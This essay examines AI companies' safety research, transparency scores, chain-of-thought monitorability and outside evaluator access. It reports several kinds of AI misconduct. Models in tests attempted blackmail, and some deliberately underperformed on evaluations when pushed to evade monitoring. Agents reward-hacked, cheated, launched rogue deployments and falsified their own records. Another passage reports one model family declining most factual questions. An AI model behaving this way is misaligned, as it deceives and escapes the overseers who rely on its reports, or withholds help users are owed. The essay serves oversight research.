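A count of published papers gives a rough idea of how much safety research AI companies release. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. The count is now old, and it cannot show what share of their research the companies did not publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished.

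Transparency is easier to measure, and the most systematic attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the company has published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluations.

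Seven of the companies submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
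|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The December 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the old indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and added 55 new ones. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

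Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but did not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Score changes also varied widely by company. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost 6 or fewer, and IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the index's history. This variation suggests that transparency depends mostly on how much each company cares about it.

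The index doesn't count safety research, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. Anthropic gave away Petri but earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model. Developers can also benefit from open research without being open themselves. xAI tied for the lowest score on the index and used Petri a few months later.

### Safetywashing

People who count safety papers or compare safety scores assume that work labelled as safety makes models safer. Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company or researcher presents general capability progress as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure how far this is possible.

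They first gave each of several dozen language models a single capability score, based on standard tests of skills such as reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge. If *z*(*i*, *j*) is the result of model *i* on test *j*, adjusted so that all tests have the same scale, the model's capability score is the weighted sum

*C*(*i*) = *w*(1)·*z*(*i*, 1) + *w*(2)·*z*(*i*, 2) + … + *w*(*n*)·*z*(*i*, *n*).

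The researchers chose the weights *w* by principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the combination of results that best captures the differences between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If the correlation is close to 1, the more capable model almost always scores as safer, and a developer can raise the safety score just by building a more capable model. If it is close to 0, the benchmark measures something that does not come with general capability.

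Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability. These include tests of ethical knowledge and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) was much less correlated with capability. More capable models had more knowledge useful in making weapons, which made them more dangerous. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

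A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with model capability. If more capable models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are better off. But the improvement would probably have come anyway, so a developer that attributes it to its safety work is claiming too much credit.

In 2025, Ren and colleagues followed up with MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. The tester asks a model a question in a situation that rewards lying, then asks for its view in a neutral setting and compares the two answers. Ren and colleagues found that larger models knew more but were not more honest. So some later safety benchmarks do measure something other than capability.

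Even a benchmark like MASK can be hard to interpret. xAI reported that Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases on a modified version of MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4, and suggested that better instruction-following may explain the improvement. xAI also attributed the model's greater willingness to help with misuse, when a system prompt encouraged it, to better instruction-following. If both explanations are right, the same gain in capability made the model look safer on one test and more dangerous on another. xAI published both results, but a company that published only the first could have claimed a safety improvement without saying anything false.

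### Why companies withhold findings

Some safety research stays unpublished for ordinary reasons. The result may be minor, or the researchers may prefer starting the next experiment to spending weeks writing up the last one. Companies also hold findings back deliberately, for five reasons.

The first is commercial advantage. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told them the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors.

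One reply draws on the philosopher Michael Strevens's (2017) model of research groups racing towards the same discovery. If sharing information speeds up every group in the same proportion, each is as likely to win as before, and all of them finish sooner. Sharing a way to detect deception in AI models plausibly meets this condition better than sharing a new training technique, because it doesn't bring a trailing company much closer to the leader. The reply is weaker for safety features that customers pay for, such as resistance to hidden instructions, because a company loses a selling point if its rivals catch up.

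Embarrassment is another reason companies withhold research. The Financial Times report described reluctance at Google DeepMind to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attempted blackmail in a fictional test scenario, and much of the press coverage treated this as a fault of Claude in particular. A company can reduce the embarrassment by testing competitors' models too. Anthropic did so soon afterwards with 16 models from several developers and found similar behaviour in others. This works only if the problem is common, so a developer whose model is unusually bad still has a strong reason not to publish.

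Lawyers may also advise against publishing, because plaintiffs can use a company's research against it, as California did in its suit against OpenAI. But staying silent may not protect the company, because a court can order it to hand over internal documents, and a jury may judge it more harshly for hiding a danger than for warning about it. A company that does not expect to be sued may still choose not to publish, and some may decide not to investigate a danger at all so that they have nothing to hand over.

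Safety findings can also reveal secrets about how to make models more capable. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, and it became one of the techniques behind commercial chatbots. A company can often avoid the problem by publishing tests and results without its training methods. xAI could use Petri without learning how Anthropic trains Claude. It is harder to separate the two in research on supervising very capable models, since a better way to correct a model's work may also be a better way to train it.

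The strongest case for secrecy is that published research can be misused. A detailed report on how to bypass a model's safeguards is useful to attackers until developers fix the weakness. Security researchers have long told the affected company first and published later, often without the details an attacker would need. The same approach can work in AI, but some weaknesses have no known fix, and leaving out details makes a finding harder to replicate.

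Outsiders will find these motives hard to tell apart, and a company embarrassed by a result can say it is worried about misuse. One partial check is to ask the company to show the work in confidence to an outside expert. Sharing it that way would add little to the risk of misuse, so a company that refuses probably has another reason.

### Total research transparency

The most radical alternative to selective publication is to open up nearly all AI research. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses such a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposal is part of *Plan A*, the group's plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Roughly, everyone could see anything that an AI researcher at a company can see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run any experiment that the researcher can run.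 Model weights, customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay protected.

Cotra works at METR and bases her case on its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which assessed the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. Her team had to send the companies specific questions that were obviously connected to that risk. They could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but they could not ask for a detailed description of the training process, which might have revealed problems that nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff worked on the answers, and the companies could redact what METR made public. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the information. When they could talk to more of their peers, new considerations quickly came up.

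Under total transparency, outside scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts matter. They could discuss a worrying practice with anyone and, once they agreed that it was dangerous, check whether a company was doing it. Researchers at rival companies would be among the best observers, since they have the expertise and a motive to report a competitor. Cotra adds that a company would find it much harder to build secret loyalties into systems that governments and armies may come to depend on.

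Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Total transparency would also spread capability findings along with safety findings, which could help careless developers catch up, and people looking for ways around safeguards could run experiments too. *Plan A* addresses part of these risks by letting participating countries ban practices they come to regard as dangerous, so its openness depends on an enforceable agreement.

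Cotra thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is the most likely outcome, and METR is trying to develop one. She thinks such a system could achieve a lot, but that anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

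## How published research makes commitments checkable

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise without seeing everything inside it, but they have to know what would count as keeping it. A developer that promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities could technically keep that promise by asking a model one question about viruses. The promise starts to constrain the developer once someone has defined the test, the threshold at which the developer must act, and the acceptable chance that the test misses a real danger.

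Suppose a developer lets a model attempt a dangerous task ten times and it fails every time. If the model's true chance of success is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, or about 5% when *p* is 26%. Ten failures therefore can't confidently rule out a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, which is often enough for an attacker who can keep trying. After 100 straight failures, the developer could rule out success rates above about 3%. If the commitment doesn't specify the number of attempts, the developer can choose how high a success rate its test might miss.

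The result also depends on how hard the testers try. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first run a new model on a small set of development tasks to choose suitable software for it to work with and fix spurious failures. A developer that skipped this step might get a lower, more reassuring score and could still truthfully say it had run the test.

### One threshold, from test to safeguard

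The safety framework began as a research proposal that METR introduced in 2023, before any company had such a policy. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework requires strong safeguards for such a model while OpenAI is still developing it, as well as at release.

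The definition does not include a score. In system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) for some earlier models, OpenAI reported results on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can exploit 40 known, serious flaws in web applications. Anyone can inspect that test, but exploiting a known flaw is easier than finding a new one in a well-protected system. A very low score would suggest that a model is below Critical. A high score would not settle whether the model had reached Critical, so someone at the company would have to judge the rest of the evidence.

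In August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability" and, without waiting for confirmation, required its strictest security for any work involving them. A significant number of workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold for critical capability and released it with further protections.

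| Step | What OpenAI reported for Astra | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the threshold | A description of Critical in words | Yes |
| Test the model | Significantly stronger cyber capabilities | Partly: they can run public tests on the released version, but its safeguards may hide what it can do |
| Decide whether it has crossed the threshold | First "may have", then a firm yes | No |
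| Secure development | Stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, paused workloads | No |
| Protect the released model | More resistance to jailbreaks | Partly: researchers can try to break it |

The pauses delayed OpenAI's work, so the threshold seems to have had some effect even where outsiders could not check it. But the pauses followed the Hugging Face attack, which might have led the company to stop some of this work anyway.

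Outsiders often can't tell who has the authority to act on a result. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI modeled a typical developer from public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). They found no publicly named person or team for several tasks in the published frameworks, including pausing or restricting a model. One named role could approve a model for temporary use before an audit was complete, but they found nobody publicly named who could withdraw that approval.

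Promises to monitor AI agents can be vague. OpenAI said that another model reviewed about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, roughly 30 minutes later. Anthropic used a layered system in which people read about 30 summaries a week. Both companies could truthfully say that they monitored their agents, so a useful promise would have to specify how much they review, how soon, and who or what does the reviewing.

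### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) argued that this offers a rare chance to catch a model that intends to misbehave, because an automated monitor can read the text and flag suspicious plans. Models that exploit flaws in their training often write that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". On hard tasks, today's models have to write down some of their reasoning because their design limits how many steps they can take without it. On easier tasks, they tend to write it down but don't have to, which makes monitoring less reliable.

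The authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, but wrote as individuals. They warned that developers could easily lose the ability to read a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader sees the reasoning and marks down attempts that look bad, the model may learn to write more presentable reasoning without behaving any better. New designs that let models think more without text could also make the written reasoning less informative.

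Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of readability, publish the scores in system cards, and take them into account when training and releasing models. If readability fell during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. They did not ask for an unconditional promise to leave a model's reasoning alone, because that could rule out forms of training that directly correct the reasoning and might turn out to make the model much safer.

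Researchers soon published tests of monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provided a prompt that any capable language model can use to rate how legible another model's written reasoning is and how much of the relevant thinking it covers. OpenAI built a larger set of tests that measure whether a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, including misbehaviour. It then published data and code so that other developers could report scores, although some of the tests depend on private or restricted data. It also added results to the system cards of several older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

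OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already argued against training on the reasoning in 2024, when it launched its first reasoning model, before the joint paper appeared. The paper gave companies a common explanation of why the practice matters and recommended publishing scores that outsiders could track from one model to the next.

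### Lapses and a falling score

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that graders sometimes saw models' reasoning by accident during training. Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, lists three incidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The first affected Claude Opus 4 and followed a miscommunication. Later, a technical error exposed a small amount of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning. Another error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought in training for Claude Mythos. The same error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after noticing the earlier error in Opus 4.6.

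OpenAI found its own lapses by building a system to search past training runs for them. The affected graders scored 1.5% of the attempts in one part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. Without the earlier research, few people would have recognised this technical detail as a safety failure, and OpenAI would have had little reason to build the system.

Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning is not enough to keep it readable. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it wrote there. A few months earlier, OpenAI had published a study titled *Reasoning models struggle to control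 their chains of thought, and that's good*. On OpenAI's measure of this control, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to Forkast.

Part of the concern was about Astra's "looped" architecture, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that warned about such designs.

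Architecture is only one of the things that can make a model harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better basic training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The paper relied on indirect measures but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its own tests of unreleased models also indicated that several properties monitors depend on are weakening.

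A developer can therefore keep a promise about its training methods while what the promise was meant to protect gets worse. A promise to maintain a minimum readability score would address this more directly, but the 2025 paper proposed no minimum, and OpenAI released Astra with its lower score.

OpenAI's defence is that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flagging system relies even partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could be because the system missed more of this behaviour.

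### When a test stops working

Research can also undermine a promise by showing that its test has become uninformative. METR's best-known measure, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the 50% time horizon. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which has roughly this form:

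*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ).

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

The estimate needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than *h*. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the test gives little information about where its limit lies. METR's current set has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

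If a developer had promised to add safeguards once a model's horizon reached 40 hours, METR's tasks could not reliably show whether the model had crossed that line, and the developer could truthfully say that no test had found it over the limit. METR also cannot accurately measure the horizon at a 99% success rate, because that would take many more tasks. A promise about how reliably a model can do something dangerous could therefore be hard to check even at horizons well below 16 hours.

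An average can also hide information that matters for safety. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If one of the tasks it always succeeded at were dangerous, the average would not show this.

Models that recognise tests cause a different problem, because a good result may not predict how the model will behave in normal use. Meta found that recognition affected 3 of 20 evaluations, which suggests that it doesn't yet spoil most tests. But Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Testers often learn from a model's reasoning that it has recognised a test. If the reasoning becomes less informative, their other results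 become less trustworthy too.

OpenAI's tests of Astra gave a reason to worry about capability thresholds. When pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI got these results largely by instructing the model to behave this way, and it reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Still, a score below a threshold is weaker evidence of safety if the model can underperform on purpose.

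Sometimes developers discover gaps in their tests only when they use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model designed for long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and later restored limited access. If it had promised only to run its existing tests, it could have left the model in use without breaking that promise.

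A commitment can allow for broken tests by specifying what happens when a result is uncertain. For example, it can treat a model as dangerous until there is good evidence that it isn't, much as OpenAI did when it tightened security for Astra. Safety cases go further by requiring the developer to argue for safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Losing a test then removes part of the argument instead of counting as a pass.

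In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that developers should be able to support before they continue:

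- training did not reward the model for subverting its developers;
- strong tests found no tendency to do so;
- the model never attempted it during internal use;
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo cites the 2025 paper on readable reasoning for the last claim. A finding that monitors are getting worse would directly weaken a safety case that includes this claim, but not a general promise to "develop AI safely." However, the developer may still decide whether its own argument is good enough. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

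### Can companies choose tests they will pass?

Sceptics can object that this measurement changes little if companies choose the tests. A developer can report only the benchmarks on which its model looks safe, or set a threshold just above its next model's expected score. The usual reply is that other people can rerun a public method or explain its flaws.

The evidence on readable reasoning gives some support to both sides. OpenAI designed its own monitorability tests, and an earlier OpenAI report concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability. The company published the tests and then reported a substantial decline in its flagship model, which a company that wanted only flattering results might not have done. Dropping the measure just before Astra would have been conspicuous, because OpenAI had already published scores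 for its older models.

Outside criticism can improve a company's evidence, as it did when OpenAI investigated its accidental grading of models' chains of thought. OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of the investigation, in which it argued that the lapses had probably done little harm. It had found no measurable difference in the graders' scores when they could see the reasoning, and monitorability had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, writing in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the lapses had caused him. After an initial version of the review pointed out missing information, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions.

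Critics cannot resolve the remaining doubt without inside information. An effect too small to detect in the graders' scores could still matter over a very large amount of training, for example by discouraging a model from occasionally mentioning a worrying goal. To estimate that risk, a reviewer would need to know how much training OpenAI did, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research concluded that the public evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

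Rerunning the tests is difficult for a similar reason. OpenAI has generally shown users only summaries of its models' raw reasoning, so members of the public can't easily apply its published monitorability tests to its own models. Korbak and colleagues warned that showing everyone the raw text could put developers under pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, but they made no recommendation for or against doing so. Confidential testing avoids that pressure, which is one reason the AI Security Institute's results from unreleased models are valuable.

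If several developers agreed on the same measure, none of them could choose its own. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one candidate and published OpenAI's internal figures for it, despite the advantage this gave competitors. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. If the model gives probability *p*(*i*) to the word or word fragment that actually comes at position *i*, then over *N* positions the log-perplexity is

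*L* = −(1/*N*) × [log *p*(1) + log *p*(2) + … + log *p*(*N*)].

A lower *L* means better predictions. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main set of text, and OpenAI says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

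The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures but pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Developers also divide text into fragments differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. These objections are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, and OpenAI made them much easier to raise before any company had committed to a limit by publishing its figures.

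## How commitments open or restrict research

Outside researchers depend on AI companies for much of what they need to study the most capable models, including access to unreleased models, records of what AI agents did during training, and computing power. A company that promises to provide these can make new public findings possible, but it can also attach conditions that limit what researchers study and publish.

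### What promises have produced

Some companies pay for outside research. The members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) run an AI Safety Fund that supports independent work, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Companies can also donate computing power, as OpenAI did when it gave free use of its models to the METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their use over six days was worth about $400,000. It allowed them to have AI agents read far more material than three people could have.

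Access to models has led to the discovery of security flaws. OpenAI has a voluntary agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its users. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two previously unknown flaws that could have let a skilled attacker get past the product's protections. They first thought the flaws were harmless and discovered the danger only after further work, so a shorter test might have missed it.

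Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 under an arrangement that included publication. METR gathered evidence from them in February and March. It found that AI agents could start small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running without the developer's knowledge, but that these would not survive a thorough investigation, according to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*. The agents also often cheated to raise their scores. The companies could redact the public version, but they still helped produce a comparison that none of them could have made alone. METR followed up when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI gave it updated answers to key questions from the earlier exercise.

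Rivals can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results, in what OpenAI (2025) called a first-of-its-kind exercise. In one set of OpenAI's tests, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. A company that tests only its own models may not notice it has made such a trade-off. However, Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the exercise covered only models already available to the public. Outsiders could have run many similar tests, although not with the companies' private methods.

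### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike co-led the team that was to use it. The team published some research, including a study of whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones, but OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when Leike resigned.

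Leike said that OpenAI had not kept its promise. In August 2024, Altman reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of the company's computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge and Altman's version of it are different promises. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold after July 2023, 20% of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total. Altman's version could therefore require much more computing power, but it covers safety work in general, which might include filtering harmful requests in existing products. To check either version, outsiders would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had and what it counted as safety research. A company could make such a pledge verifiable by publishing both every year, though this might reveal commercially valuable information.

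### Six days inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows in unusual detail how a company's conditions affect outside research. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved. The agreement listed seven questions, six of them similar to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

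The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. They also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training. These limits excluded much of what an outsider would need to judge whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises.

The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the team back twice because the first sets of transcripts (records of each agent's actions and reasoning) were incomplete.

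| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 280 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The investigators discovered the gap by working backwards from messages the agents had sent each other. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, but the investigators could find only three of the agents that had written those 15 in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, which led to the estimate of 30%, and then assembled a fuller set of transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could trace 93 to the exact action that had produced them.

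The extra data changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own records, which a report based on the first visit would have missed. After the first visit, the investigators had offered to continue with the incomplete data as long as they could describe its limits, and OpenAI had accepted because collecting more would take too long. OpenAI changed its mind only after the second visit, when both sides had measured how much data was missing.

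Even the full set of transcripts was hard to analyse. Many were extremely long, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. They also could not run the model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder reported that METR had said a thorough investigation should include running every model involved and searching its training data for similar incidents.

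OpenAI had the right to redact anything not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. The company also removed some figures and some background on how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators could describe the terms of their access and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had redacted anything important. They wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

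METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote in a footnote that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing data, but readers cannot tell which passages they softened or left out. An evaluator with a guaranteed right to return would have less reason to worry about the company's reaction.

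### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Amodei said these embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", meaning that the company could not approve, change or block them. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment and promised "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

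Evaluators responded with a public letter asking for, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The same month, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report.

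In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

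Banning evaluators from working for more than one company might protect secrets, but it would also make research harder. METR could compare four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report* because it had information from all of them. If each company had its own evaluators who could not work elsewhere, people outside the companies might be unable to make such a comparison. Few independent researchers have the necessary skills, so exclusive contracts could also leave some developers without a good evaluator.

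Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

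Anthropic's position on new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI's reply is closer to what it had promised, but a right to redact can give a company almost as much control as a right to approve, because most of what an embedded evaluator learns is confidential. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The redacted background on the main model in the Hugging Face attack is an example.

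### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz compared their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
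- **Transluce**, a research lab that studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027.
- **Goodfire**, which develops tools for analysing what happens inside a model, will help monitor and debug training runs.

OpenAI promised these organisations some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

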